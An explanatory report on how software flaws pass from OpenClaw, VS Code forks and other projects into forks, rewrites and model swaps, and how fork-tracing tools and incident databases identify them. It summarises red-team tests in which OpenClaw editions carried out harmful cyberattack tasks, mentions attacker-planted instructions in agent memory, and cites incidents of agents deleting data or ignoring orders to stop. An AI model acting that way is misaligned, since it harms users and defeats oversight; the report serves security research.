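In an undated analysis, evidently from 2025, OX Security investigated why the two tools had not received the fix for CVE-2025-4609, a Chromium flaw for which Google had paid its finder $250,000. According to their documentation, both tools were based on VS Code 1.99.3, when the current version was 1.103.2. Their copies of Chromium were six major releases behind, while Microsoft kept the copy in VS Code up to date. OX Security concluded that the tools couldn't use the newer Chromium because they were built on an old version of VS Code.

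OX Security then looked up the old browser version in the NVD and counted at least 80 known flaws. Of those it lists, four were in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and Google had confirmed attacks using a fifth. The search it links to is for Google Chrome 132.0.6834.210, so anyone running it had to know that the tools contained Chromium, and which version.

The 80 flaws are in the browser, and OX Security did not show that an attacker could use any of them against Cursor or Windsurf. It concedes that a browser flaw may not apply to a desktop program. Some of the flaws exist only on Windows. The makers could also have repaired individual flaws without changing the browser's version number, and comparing versions wouldn't reveal those repairs. The evidence for the delay is stronger than the evidence for the danger, because the version numbers came from the makers'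 own documentation.

CVE records would not have exposed the delay. Under the CVE Program's rules, updating a faulty component does not count as a new vulnerability in the product, and the product's advisory should cite the component's existing CVE number. The 80 flaws therefore keep their Chromium CVE numbers. Cursor users would learn of the individual flaws only if Cursor's maker published an advisory citing those numbers.

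OX Security's report includes no reply from either company. It advises users to install updates as soon as they appear, which is about all that users of a closed fork can do. Its figures cover the versions of 2025, not those in use in December 2026. To find out whether the gap has closed, someone would have to repeat the comparison using the Chromium version in each current release. Even then, an outsider could confirm only that the version had changed. Checking whether the makers had patched an old version would require access to their code or a test of the program.

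### Finding unrepaired forks through shared history

Edera knew the async-tar family of forks because it maintained one of them. Most forks have no one with that knowledge, but Lefeuvre and colleagues' method uses shared commits to reconstruct how forks are related.

The researchers used Software Heritage, an archive that stores each commit once, however many projects contain it. Two projects count as forks of each other if they share at least one commit. This definition includes forks that GitHub doesn't label as forks and forks on other sites. The suspect forks came from 312 hosting sites, though 97% of the forks were on GitHub.

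They then took vulnerabilities from the OSV database, using only entries that identify the commits that introduced and fixed the vulnerability. If an entry said the vulnerability had always been there, they started from the project's first commit. They also looked for fixes that developers had cherry-picked, meaning copied as a single commit from one branch to another. The copy gets a new hash, but if its message names the original fix, the program counts it as a fix too.

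The last step is to follow each flaw forward through the history. Suppose Mailhand, the invented email agent, has three commits: A introduces the faulty permission check, B changes something else and C repairs the check. The accounting firm forks the project after B to make Ledgerhand and adds commits D and E. The program starts at A and marks B, D and E as suspect because they descend from A and don't include C. Since E is Ledgerhand's latest commit, the program reports Ledgerhand as unrepaired. If the firm merges C into its fork, the resulting commit has a repaired parent, so the program clears it. If the firm writes its own repair instead, the program still wrongly reports the fork as unrepaired.

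The program can cover so many projects because it never reads the code. The researchers estimated that earlier tools, which do analyse code, would take between 2.7 and 33,000 years to examine the same forks.

The archive data was from May 2024 and the list of flaws from November 2024. Projects had a mean of 432 suspect forks but a median of five, because most of the 2.2 million forks descended from a few very popular projects. To test the results, the researchers narrowed them to severe flaws in forks that people seemed to use. The table counts each flaw in each fork separately, because a fork can have several flaws.

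| What remains after each step | Forks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Latest revision seems unrepaired | 1,763,500 | 53,496,067 |
| On GitHub, with over 100 stars and over 10 forks | 1,364 | 30,665 |
| Severe flaw in the main branch of an active project | 179 | 1,040 |
| Fork still has every file that the repair changed | 86 | 586 |
| Database identifies the actual repair | 49 | 330 |
| No copied repair found by comparing the changes themselves | 41 | 195 |
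| No equivalent repair found by reading the code | 26 | 135 |
| Maintainer confirmed the flaw | 6 | 9 |

A researcher checked 195 pairs by reading the code. More than half came from two forks, one of which had 100 flaws. Without those two forks, the false alarm rate rises from 31% to 40%.

The maintainers' replies suggest that the true rate is higher still, since they rejected four of the 13 pairs they replied about. If those replies were typical, only about half of the original 195 pairs would be real (0.69 × 0.69 ≈ 0.48). Thirteen replies are too few for a firm estimate, and maintainers who reply may differ from those who don't. But maintainers can know things that the code doesn't show. For example, the maintainer of Sony's version of Linux explained that it runs only on ARM processors, so flaws in its x86 code don't matter.

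The method is therefore a way to decide which forks to check first. The researchers have put up a website where a maintainer or user can look up a fork or a single commit. They also built a trial tool that checks the components a project uses. The tool was run on 1,000 popular projects in the programming language Go and found ten components that might be unrepaired forks. These were used in 21 projects. The website and tool could reach people who have never heard of the original project, but those people would have to use one of them.

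### Forks the method cannot see

Nobody knows how many vulnerable forks the method misses, because no complete list exists to compare its results with. It cannot check forks without a public history, such as Cursor and Windsurf, though their makers could run the program on their own code.

The researchers' method can miss faults in heavily edited forks. They dropped a pair if the fork lacked even one of the files that the repair had changed, reasoning that the faulty code was probably gone. This removed 43% of the pairs that had reached that step. The filter recognises renamed files, but if Ledgerhand's developers moved the permission check into another file and deleted the old one, it would drop Ledgerhand even though the fault was still there. Without the filter, users would get more false alarms about code that is gone.

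The async-tar case has the information the method needs, but the results could still be wrong. OSV's *astral-tokio-tar Vulnerable to PAX Header Desynchronization* (2025) lists only Astral's repository and treats every commit before the repair as vulnerable. An ordinary lookup of a commit that exists only in tokio-tar would find nothing, but following the shared history would lead to the advisory. However, async-tar's maintainer wrote a separate patch, which the program would not count as a repair. And if Astral's repository preserves the family's whole history, the commits treated as vulnerable would include those from tar-rs, so the program would report a library that never needed this repair.

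Finding forks that missed a fix requires knowing which commit repaired the flaw, and databases often get this wrong or leave it out. Lefeuvre and colleagues checked the quality of the entries for their remaining 347 flaws and discarded 143. In many cases the entry pointed to a commit that bundled all the changes of a new release, so nobody could tell which change was the repair. They had already excluded entries that gave only version numbers.

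OpenClaw has the same gap. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all 602 security advisories that the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They searched the OSV database for the fixes but could not recover the commits for 130 advisories (22%). Those fixes may well exist in OpenClaw's history, but without a recorded commit the fork-tracing program has nothing to search for. Keeping up by hand would also be hard, because almost six advisories came out a day and a fork's maintainer would have to compare each one with the fork's code.

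Developers can also search a fork's code for the faulty pattern itself, which requires neither a shared history nor a known repair at the time of the search. Zhang and colleagues wrote rules for this from 229 of the advisories and tested them on 217 later ones. With the analysis program CodeQL, standard rules raised an alarm in a relevant file for 13.8% of the later advisories, and adding the new rules increased this to 75.1%. The test was lenient, since any alarm in a file that the repair had changed counted as a success, even if it concerned something else. It also covered only OpenClaw's own code, and the rules might match less often in a fork whose developers had restructured the program. The main drawback is false alarms. The researchers ran the rules on a June 2026 version of OpenClaw and checked a sample of 50 alarms from CodeQL and a second program, Semgrep, of which only six were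 real.

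## OpenClaw derivatives: repackaged, rewritten and run on other models

Tracing forks through shared commits works only when the code's history is public. Many OpenClaw derivatives are closed commercial products or rewrites, so someone who finds a fault in OpenClaw needs other ways to work out which derivatives share it. A coding mistake affects products that contain the same code, while a design mistake can also appear in rewrites. If the fault is in how the model responds, even two identical copies of OpenClaw can differ, because their owners may have connected them to different models.

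### Which derivatives contain OpenClaw's code

*ASTELD*, a scheme for classifying agents (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), reports that more than 50 forks, rewrites and imitations appeared within three months of OpenClaw's breakthrough. Chinese technology companies released several of them. Zhipu AI's AutoClaw and Tencent's QClaw are desktop programs that spare users OpenClaw's complicated installation. Moonshot AI's KimiClaw, MiniMax's MaxClaw and Volcano Engine's ArkClaw are hosted services.

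*A Systematic Security Evaluation of Open-Claw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes all five as editions of OpenClaw or products built on it. In its diagrams, QClaw and KimiClaw pass the user's commands to OpenClaw's own Gateway, which suggests that these products run OpenClaw itself. The evidence for AutoClaw is weaker because the paper's description of its internals doesn't mention any OpenClaw component. The paper doesn't compare the products' code or state which version of OpenClaw each one contains.

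KimiClaw shows why the product name alone may not be enough for a recall. The same name applies whether it runs in Moonshot AI's cloud or connects to a copy of OpenClaw that the user has already installed. If OpenClaw has a flaw, Moonshot AI can update the cloud copies, but users with local copies may have to update them themselves.

Li and colleagues call the best-known community projects "fresh implementations" of OpenClaw's idea rather than modified copies of its code. Four of them (nanobot, NanoClaw, PicoClaw and ZeroClaw) started between 31 January and 13 February 2026.

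| Program | Developer | Form | Does it contain OpenClaw's code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | Desktop edition | Probably, from its description |
| QClaw | Tencent | Desktop edition | Yes, from its description |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | Hosted, or connected to a local OpenClaw | Yes, from its description |
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | Hosted service | Yes, from its description |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | Hosted service | Yes, from its description |
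| nanobot | HKUDS | Rewrite in Python | No, according to Li and colleagues |
| NanoClaw | NanoCo | Rewrite in TypeScript | No, according to Li and colleagues |
| PicoClaw | Sipeed | Rewrite in Go | No, according to its developer |
| ZeroClaw | ZeroClaw project | Rewrite in Rust | No, according to Li and colleagues |

Sipeed states in PicoClaw's README that the program is "not a fork of OpenClaw, NanoBot, or any other project", but names nanobot as the inspiration. Nanobot's README in turn names OpenClaw as its inspiration. According to Sipeed, an AI agent carried out the "architecture migration" and wrote 95% of PicoClaw's core code. If that agent worked from nanobot's source, it could have reproduced a faulty rule in Go without copying any code.

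NanoClaw is harder to judge because it uses the same programming language as OpenClaw. NanoCo's *NanoClaw*, the project's website, gives its size as about 29,300 lines of TypeScript, against 434,453 for OpenClaw. At 7% of the size, NanoClaw can't contain most of OpenClaw, but it could still contain a few copied files. According to VentureBeat (2026), its developers built it on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for making agents. A flaw in that toolkit could affect NanoClaw even if OpenClaw didn't have it.

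Rewrites also get forked. By late April 2026 NanoClaw had about 12,600 forks and 28,000 stars, a ratio that Li and colleagues call anomalous. The project also appears to have changed its address. The README in one user's fork tells users to download the code from an account called "qwibitai", while the README in another fork gives "nanocoai". Anyone issuing a warning about NanoClaw would soon face the same problems with names and forks as they would with OpenClaw.

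Switching to a rewrite may not remove an old problem either. ZeroClaw can import an OpenClaw user's workspace, memory and configuration, so someone who switches to avoid a flaw in OpenClaw's code could bring along an unsafe setting or an instruction that an attacker planted in memory.

### Inherited flaws and repeated flaws

360 Vulnerability Research Institute, part of a Chinese security company, used an AI agent to search OpenClaw and ten derivatives for vulnerabilities. Its *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026) lists four flaws in OpenClaw and 19 in the derivatives, including seven in Nanobot, two in PicoClaw, and one each in AutoClaw, QClaw and ZeroClaw. These counts don't rank the products by safety, because the report doesn't show that the agent searched each one equally hard.

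The institute also looked at how five commercial derivatives were built and found that they generally use OpenClaw as the core and add features around it. Some include a prebuilt copy of OpenClaw in their own installer. The latest version of one enterprise product still had an OpenClaw flaw that let people bypass a login check, because the developers had packaged the product without moving to OpenClaw's repaired version.

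This is the easiest kind of inheritance to trace. The institute's agent identifies a product's components and checks them against a list of known vulnerabilities, so it doesn't need the product's history or a matching name. Repairing the product is slower because, according to the institute, downstream developers often get no advance warning and then have to repackage, test and distribute the new version. If they have modified OpenClaw heavily, an upgrade may break their own features.

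Other flaws were in features that vendors had added, such as a browser controller and an email add-on. OpenClaw doesn't have these features, so a vendor's customers, but not OpenClaw's users, need to be told about such flaws, even when OpenClaw itself has no known flaws.

The rewrites repeated some of OpenClaw's mistakes. In one, a filter meant to block the agent from internal network addresses missed an unusual way of writing them, as OpenClaw's filter had. In another, the developers failed to check the names of incoming files, a mistake made earlier in OpenClaw. The 360 Vulnerability Research Institute blames the shared design. That may be part of the explanation, but both mistakes are common in software that handles web addresses and uploads, and the institute didn't compare the rewrites with agents unrelated to OpenClaw. The cases do show that developers who rewrite OpenClaw from scratch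 still have to test for its old flaws.

New code can add flaws too. The developers of one rewrite added a pairing code to make logging in safer and limited the number of guesses. The limit relied on information that an attacker could falsify, so an attacker could bypass it and keep guessing the code until they got in.

The institute reported all 23 flaws to the developers and to two Chinese vulnerability databases. Each flaw has its own number, but the published list has no column for a related earlier flaw in OpenClaw or for the repaired version. The detailed cases use invented labels such as "Claw1" to make attacks harder, so a customer of the enterprise product can't tell from the report that their product contained the outdated copy of OpenClaw. The developer received the warning and could choose whether to pass it on.

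### Six products and 205 test cases

A component list doesn't show how an agent will behave, such as whether it will help someone collect passwords. Wang and colleagues investigated this in April 2026 by giving the same 205 harmful or suspicious tasks to OpenClaw and the five company editions. The tasks fall into 13 categories, based on a public catalogue of the stages of a cyberattack. They tested OpenClaw twice, with a different model each time.

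| Product | Model | Attacks that succeeded, of 205 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| QClaw | Claude Sonnet 4 | 113 | 55.1% |
| AutoClaw | GLM-4.6V | 102 | 49.8% |
| KimiClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 84 | 41.0% |
| ArkClaw | Not named | 61 | 29.8% |
| OpenClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 50 | 24.4% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 mini | 40 | 19.5% |
| MaxClaw | Not named | 33 | 16.1% |

(The shares come from the counts. A summary table in the paper has slightly lower figures, apparently because someone divided by 206.)

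OpenClaw's results are evidently a poor guide to those of its editions. MaxClaw did slightly better than OpenClaw, while QClaw carried out nearly three times as many of the tasks as OpenClaw did on GPT-5.4 mini. Only two comparisons keep either the model or the product fixed. Most rows differ in both, so they can't show which one caused the difference.

| Category | Cases | OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini | OpenClaw, Kimi K2.5 | KimiClaw, Kimi K2.5 |
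|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information about a target | 14 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Exploring the system | 29 | 16 | 14 | 20 |
| Obtaining passwords and keys | 14 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Sending data out | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Preparing resources for an attack | 14 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Running malicious code | 12 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Spreading to other computers | 12 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| All 13 categories | 205 | 40 | 50 | 84 |

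In the same framework, replacing GPT-5.4 mini with Kimi K2.5 raised the number of successful attacks from 40 to 50. If the two sets of results were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Both models received the same tasks, so comparing the results case by case would be a more sensitive test, but the paper gives only totals.

The categories are too small for firm conclusions. The rate for obtaining passwords and keys rose from 0% to 28.57%, but that was only four cases out of 14. GPT-5.4 mini was not safer in every category, since it carried out two more of the tasks that involved exploring the system.

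The difference was larger in the second comparison, where both products ran on Kimi K2.5. Attacks succeeded 50 times against OpenClaw and 84 times against KimiClaw, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was widest for attacks that ran malicious code or spread to other computers, but KimiClaw was better at protecting passwords and preventing data leaks. Wang and colleagues attribute the overall gap to the framework, particularly deeper use of tools and looser controls while the agent runs.

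Something other than the choice of model probably made KimiClaw easier to misuse, but the test can't show what it was. KimiClaw places a web page and a plug-in between the user and OpenClaw, and the page blocks messages that contain certain sensitive words. That filter may explain some of the categories in which KimiClaw did better. The two products may also have had different standing instructions, permissions, add-ons or versions of OpenClaw. The sample results also come from different operating systems, Windows for AutoClaw and Linux for KimiClaw.

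Changing the framework made a difference of 34 cases, compared with ten for changing the model, but that isn't enough to conclude that the framework matters more. Each figure comes from a single pair, and another pair of models might differ far more. The paper also reports no repeat runs, and because agents vary from run to run, some cases would probably have a different result in a second test.

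What counts as a failure is also debatable. Many successes were for ordinary diagnostic work, such as displaying a computer's network settings, which either an administrator or an attacker might want to do. Wang and colleagues discuss this ambiguity but still count such cases as successful attacks. They also claim that agents are much riskier than the models inside them, but they don't test this directly because they report no success rates for the models alone.

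One finding about QClaw seems to be a clerical error. Wang and colleagues also sort the attacks by the stage of the agent's work that they target. They report that only 17 of 84 attacks on QClaw's tool use succeeded, and conclude that this is the one stage QClaw protects well. But the categories they assign to that stage add up to 47 successes, or 56%. Seventeen is MaxClaw's figure for the same stage, so someone probably copied it into the wrong table. A company that relied on the published conclusion would underestimate the risk of attacks on QClaw's tool use.

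### What a model swap does to an old finding

Switching models normally doesn't fix a flaw in the framework's code, such as OpenClaw's crafted-link vulnerability, CVE-2026-25253. A warning about such a flaw should therefore apply whichever model is in use.

When an owner switches OpenClaw to another model, a test result from the old model doesn't establish whether the agent will misbehave on the new one. OpenClaw on GPT-5.4 mini refused all 14 tasks about passwords and keys, but an owner who then switched to Kimi K2.5 could not rely on that result. An owner who switched from Kimi K2.5 to GPT-5.4 mini could not assume the problem was gone either, because a model that fails 19% of the time would still pass 14 independent trials about one time in twenty.

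Showing that a failure is rare takes many more trials. If the model fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure rate of 1%, it takes 299 trials for this chance to drop below 5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester therefore needs about 300 runs without a failure, on the same framework, settings and tools that the owner will use. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of request that the tester tried.

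Many faults, including Mailhand's, involve both the code and the model. Mailhand's developers should fix the permission check even if a more cautious model would offer some protection, because the owner could change the model again.

### Searching unrelated code for a known flaw

Finding a known flaw in a rewrite means searching for the same mistake in differently written code. Dong, Chen and colleagues (*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, 2026) built a program called INFRASCOPE to do this. It starts from a flaw already found elsewhere and uses AI models to read code.

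The researchers first checked whether there was enough to search for. They collected 688 public repositories of software for training, running and connecting AI models, along with 251 published vulnerabilities. Similar mistakes recurred in programs that did similar jobs. For example, nine flaws in five projects came from loading model files unsafely.

They also noticed a jump in new agent projects in February 2026, the month after OpenClaw became famous. Of that month's 53 new projects, they judged 36 to be like OpenClaw, nine partly like it and eight unlike it. The 36 similar projects didn't necessarily copy OpenClaw's code. Only six of the 428 repositories in the collection whose latest update came in March resembled OpenClaw, so most of the February projects probably stopped being updated within weeks. If they have OpenClaw's flaws, there may be nobody left to fix them.

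INFRASCOPE works through five steps:

1. It describes the known flaw in general terms: where untrusted input enters, what the program does with it, which dangerous operation it reaches and what check is missing.
2. It sorts the files of each program it might search by the job they do, and maps which parts call which others.
3. It ranks these programs by how closely they resemble the original in purpose, users, parts and outside components, and selects the closest.
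4. It reads the parts that do the same job as the faulty one, then the parts directly connected to them, then the rest. Along the way it notes which files it has read and which suspicions it has ruled out.
5. It checks whether an attacker could really reach each suspected flaw. Where this is safe, it builds a test attack and tries it in an isolated container.

LlamaFactory and ms-swift, two separate programs for training models, show why the general description matters. Both let a user name an adapter, a small file that modifies a model, and loaded it without a safety check. LlamaFactory's web page passed the file's location directly to the code that loaded it. ms-swift passed the location through a separate command first, so a tool that followed only direct function calls could have missed the connection. INFRASCOPE found the connection by starting from the published flaw in LlamaFactory.

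In the main test, Dong and colleagues gave INFRASCOPE eight known flaws and 20 programs to search. They gave the same task to the coding agent Claude Code and to Vulnhalla, which combines ordinary code analysis with a language model. The researchers then judged every report by hand.

| Tool | Correct reports | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFRASCOPE | 24 | 7 | 77.4% | 34.8% |
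| Claude Code | 25 | 39 | 39.1% | 36.2% |
| Vulnhalla | 10 | 16 | 38.5% | 14.5% |

INFRASCOPE's precision, the share of its reports that were correct, was 77.4%, which is high enough for a maintainer to read every report. Recall is the share of real flaws that a tool found, and INFRASCOPE missed 45 of 69. Its true recall is even lower if any flaws escaped all three tools, because the 69 include only flaws that at least one tool reported.

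According to Dong and colleagues, INFRASCOPE missed flaws mainly because it looked for the particular pattern of the known flaw, while the other tools had only the general type of flaw to guide them. It also missed some because it inspects each program in at most three rounds. In GPT-SoVITS, a speech program, it used up its rounds before opening the relevant files. With a higher limit, it found the flaws after the eighth round, at about three times the cost. Most of the false alarms flagged dangerous behavior that the program was meant to have, such as a notebook tool letting users run their own code.

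This last problem will probably be common with agents, because they are built to run commands and handle files. A search program can detect that an agent runs a command, but a person has to judge whether whoever gave the instruction had permission.

Starting from one flaw in how OpenClaw approves commands, INFRASCOPE found three similar flaws elsewhere in OpenClaw. The researchers hadn't designed its file categories for programs like OpenClaw, and it found the third flaw only after they corrected its classification of the files. They didn't search the 36 lookalike projects, so it is still unknown how well the method works on rewrites of OpenClaw.

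An INFRASCOPE match shows a link that package names and commit histories would not, but maintainers still have to confirm it. By the time of the paper, they had acknowledged 11 of the more than 20 new flaws, and four had CVE numbers. A result with no match deserves much less weight, given how much INFRASCOPE missed.

### Models that change unseen

Someone has to notice a model swap before they can retest the agent. Model providers commonly offer a fixed version, often with a date in its name, and a shorter alias that they can later point to a newer version. An owner who chose the alias may therefore get a different model without changing any settings. If the agent then causes harm, an incident report that gives only the alias doesn't identify the model. Investigators also need the time of the request and the provider's record of which version the alias pointed to then.

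Aliases can exist inside the agent too. PicoClaw's sample settings have one field for the owner's name for a model and another for the model to contact. An owner could switch to a different model and keep the old name, and a log that recorded only the name would not show the switch.

Some agents switch between models all the time. PicoClaw can send simple questions to cheaper models, and Wang and colleagues describe AutoClaw and MaxClaw as choosing a model to suit the task. Agents may also have a fallback model that takes over when the usual one is unavailable. A failure might then occur only on simple questions or during an outage, and a tester who tried only the main model would miss it. An SBOM can list the models an agent may use, but identifying the one that handled a particular request requires a log of each call.

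QClaw's test result shows how easily this information gets lost. Wang and colleagues say QClaw comes with models such as Kimi K2.5 and lets the user switch to DeepSeek, GLM or Qwen with one click. But they attribute the test result to Claude Sonnet 4, which isn't among the models they name. The 55.1% is therefore a result for QClaw with Claude Sonnet 4, and other users may be running QClaw with a different model.

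Even a model running on its owner's computer can change its behavior while keeping the same name. Waqas (2026), in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents*, reports a flaw that let websites change a local model's template and plant lasting instructions. A template is the text that surrounds a user's request before the model receives it. It is separate from the model's weights, so a fingerprint of the weights alone would not reveal the change.

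In other cases users don't know which model they are using. The paper by Wang and colleagues names no model for ArkClaw or MaxClaw, so readers can't tell whether a problem in a particular model affects either product. Cursor, which makes the coding tool of the same name, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without naming the model it was based on. A user then noticed an identifier that referred to Kimi K2.5, and Cursor's staff confirmed that they had started from that model and trained it further. Until then, a Composer 2 user who read a warning about Kimi K2.5 had no reason to think it was relevant.

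### What tests of model ancestry can establish

An identifier like the one in Composer 2 is a useful clue to a model's origin, but it is only a name, and someone could have left it there by mistake. For Composer 2, the developer confirmed the origin. When a developer doesn't comment, outsiders can look for signs of common origin in the models themselves.

The best evidence comes from the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Further training usually changes them only a little, so a model and its descendant remain far more alike than two models that started from different random numbers. Simple comparisons can fail if someone has rearranged the weights without changing the model's answers, but a test can allow for this. An exact fingerprint of the file can't link a model to its descendant, because any further training changes the fingerprint.

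Users can't download the weights of Composer 2 or most other closed models. Outsiders can only send the same questions to the suspected parent, the suspected descendant and several unrelated models, then compare the answers. If the suspected pair agree much more often than the unrelated models do, they may have a common origin. But a model trained on another model's answers also gives similar answers, without containing its weights. Standing instructions and filters can hide a real connection, and an alias may switch to another model halfway through the test.

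A model's ancestry also doesn't establish whether it still has a particular failure. If researchers found that Kimi K2.5 tended to follow instructions hidden in documents, they would have good reason to test Composer 2 for the same weakness. Cursor's further training could have removed the weakness, left it unchanged or made it worse, and only testing Composer 2 in the product people use would show which.

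## How incident databases identify an agent

Incident databases collect public accounts of events such as an agent deleting somebody's email. The first account tends to be a post or news story that gives the product's name and little more, whereas someone who finds a flaw in an agent's code can usually name the package and version they examined. To help trace a fault, a record has to identify the software well enough for someone to find other installations where the same thing could happen.

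### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 records about AI agents, covering events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Its makers call it "CVE for agent incidents" in *About AIR* because it gives each event a permanent number that anyone can cite.

The registry (AIR) covers more than harmful incidents. Of its records, 110 concern attacks or attempted attacks and 92 concern failures without an attacker. Another 199 mostly concern responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities, and 86 concern research demonstrations. A separate field shows whether anyone suffered real consequences.

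A record can cover one event, one attack campaign, one coordinated advisory or one distinct vulnerability. Ten articles about the same event produce one record, and so does a campaign with thousands of victims. A vulnerability and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question about harm.

Each record has a number. AIR-2025-0061, for example, covers a coding agent on the Replit platform that reportedly deleted a live database. The curators never reassign a number. If they merge two records, the old number becomes an alias for the surviving one.

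The curators admit a record only after retrieving at least one source and copying a sentence from it that establishes the event. They rate 457 records as high confidence and 30, which rest on secondary reports, as medium. Another 52 leads had no retrievable source and are not counted. Kumar and colleagues point out that the quoted sentence proves only that a source made the claim.

The curators started with 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability advisories, news reports and court records. To find duplicates, they looked for pairs with the same identifier, source or quotation, the same vendor and date, or similar titles. One curator reviewed every proposed match, and merging the duplicates removed 115 candidates.

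This method should work for a renamed product if both reports cite the same CVE number. It is less reliable for accidents, which usually have no CVE number. Suppose one newspaper reports that Clawdbot deleted a user's files and another reports the same event under the name OpenClaw. The two articles may share no quotations, and their titles may differ. The curators also compare codenames, but this only helps if someone knows that the two names belong to one program.

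### Which fields describe the software

AIR's published scheme includes a vendor field, a "target" field that presumably holds the product, and an optional link to a CVE record. Other fields cover how the event began, who acted, what safeguards existed and what remedy followed. The scheme lists no field for the product's version, the AI model, the model's dated snapshot, a former product name or a parent project. The full codebook is in the paper's accompanying files and may include a minor field for one of these. AIR's website says that "renamed records redirect", but this refers to record names, not product names.

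The Agent Incident Registry's *Submit an incident* form has fields for a source, a description of what happened and a contact address. It has none for the version or model, although the person who ran the agent may be the only one who can look them up.

Visitors can filter the records by vendor, but this can miss incidents involving forks. In the invented example of Mailhand, the email agent with a faulty permission check, the accounting firm is the vendor of the fork Ledgerhand. Filtering by Mailhand's vendor would exclude an incident involving Ledgerhand, even though the faulty code came from Mailhand.

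Adding fields to AIR would not be enough, because its sources often lack the information. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't establish whether safeguards worked, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. A new field for the agent's version would probably start out mostly empty too.

### Why the counts are not failure rates

AIR can't provide a failure rate because it has no denominator, such as the number of agents in use or tasks attempted. Its counts also depend heavily on who publishes. Kumar and colleagues' main analysis covers 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, and one security research website is the first source for 75 of them. Real harm occurred in 24% of the 336 records. Excluding that website raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%, even though the agents are no more dangerous.

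The mix of records matters even more. Of the 202 records of attacks, attempts and failures without an attacker in the full catalogue, 179 involved real harm. The other 285 records are disclosures and demonstrations, and only five of them involved real harm. A company that encourages researchers to report flaws could therefore appear in many records without its customers suffering more harm.

The number of records also does not measure the size of the affected population. One AIR record covers a research demonstration with more than 30,000 downloads but counts the same as a record about one person's data. A single record could also cover a flaw in Mailhand and fifty forks.

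### OpenClaw in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database covers AI systems of all kinds. Its editors distinguish between a report, which is a source document, and an incident, which is the event that one or more reports describe. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) instructs editors to add later articles and lawsuits to the existing incident. A vulnerability that hasn't led to harm or near harm is classed as an "issue" rather than an incident. OpenClaw's crafted-link flaw could therefore have an AIR record without qualifying as an incident in this database.

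In the AI Incident Database, four fields record the developer, the deployer (whoever chose or operated the system), the harmed parties and the implicated systems. The last field holds named products and models, and editors can add a general class. The page for one such class, *AI agent systems*, lists an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Such a class helps when nobody knows the product, but it is too broad for tracing one fault.

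The AI Incident Database's page for OpenClaw links it to five incidents. The database's *OpenClaw users* gives details of the email case.

| Incident | What reportedly happened | Developers listed include | Model named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1368 | Malicious add-ons stole passwords and keys | OpenClaw | None |
| 1373 | An agent published an accusatory post about a software maintainer | OpenClaw, Moltbook | Not identified |
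| 1542 | An agent tried to delete Summer Yue's emails despite orders to stop | Peter Steinberger | None |
| 1642 | An agent removed a gym member from a waiting list | Peter Steinberger, Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 1646 | Hackers used agents to break into Taiwanese government systems | Peter Steinberger, Nous Research | None |

The entries identify OpenClaw in different ways. A search for OpenClaw as a developer would find two incidents, and a search for Steinberger would find the other three. A search of titles would miss the gym incident, whose title names only the model, although its list of implicated systems includes OpenClaw. The best-known name in the case of the accusatory post is "MJ Rathbun", which belonged to that one agent.

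None of the five summaries gives an OpenClaw version. The one about Yue's emails is the most useful to owners of other agents. Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, said the agent lost the instruction to ask for approval during context compaction, when an agent shortens its working record to fit the model's limit. Developers of a fork or rewrite could test for this fault, but the summary doesn't specify which OpenClaw releases had it.

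Web searches found no page in the AI Incident Database under the name Clawdbot or Moltbot. This may be partly because all five incidents date from after the final rename on 30 January. Still, someone who installed clawdbot in January and looks for incidents under that name could conclude that there were none. News articles that mention the earlier names can help. In February, Fortune (2026) described OpenClaw as "previously Clawdbot/Moltbot", so a text search for any of the three names would find that article.

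The searches returned the AI Incident Database's page *Moltbook*, about a social network for agents. Moltbook has its own incident, in which an exposed database allegedly revealed private messages. It is a separate product from Moltbot, although its name looks like a variant.

When an agent is renamed, editors can merge its two entries and keep the retired name as an alias. For a fork, they could keep separate entries and record an explicit relationship between them. But the merge tool suggests pairs with similar names, and an editor can't undo a merge through the ordinary interface. Merging Moltbot with Moltbook, for example, would attach incidents to the wrong product. Atherton and McGregor also warn against treating two entries as related merely because they appear in the same incident.

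### When a second incident is a variant

The AI Incident Database also has a category for repeated events, called variants. A variant is a distinct incident that involves the same intelligent system as a known incident and has substantially similar causes and harms. The category was introduced when the database had slightly over 400 incidents and generative AI was expected to bring many more. It was meant to handle that increase and to assemble large sets of similar examples.

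If hidden instructions in an email cause a second copy of Mailhand to run a harmful command, that incident is a variant of the first. It would still be a variant if Mailhand had been renamed Postwright, provided the editor knew about the rename. The definition doesn't settle whether Ledgerhand is the same intelligent system as Mailhand, or whether Mailhand remains the same system after a model swap. A rewrite with the same faulty check would presumably be a different system, though its owner needs the same warning.

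Incidents that look alike can also have different faults. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites two accidents involving the same model of self-driving vehicle and similar harm. Unexpected braking triggered one, and the other followed the misidentification of a stop sign. A database that grouped them by product and harm would suggest a common fault that may not exist.

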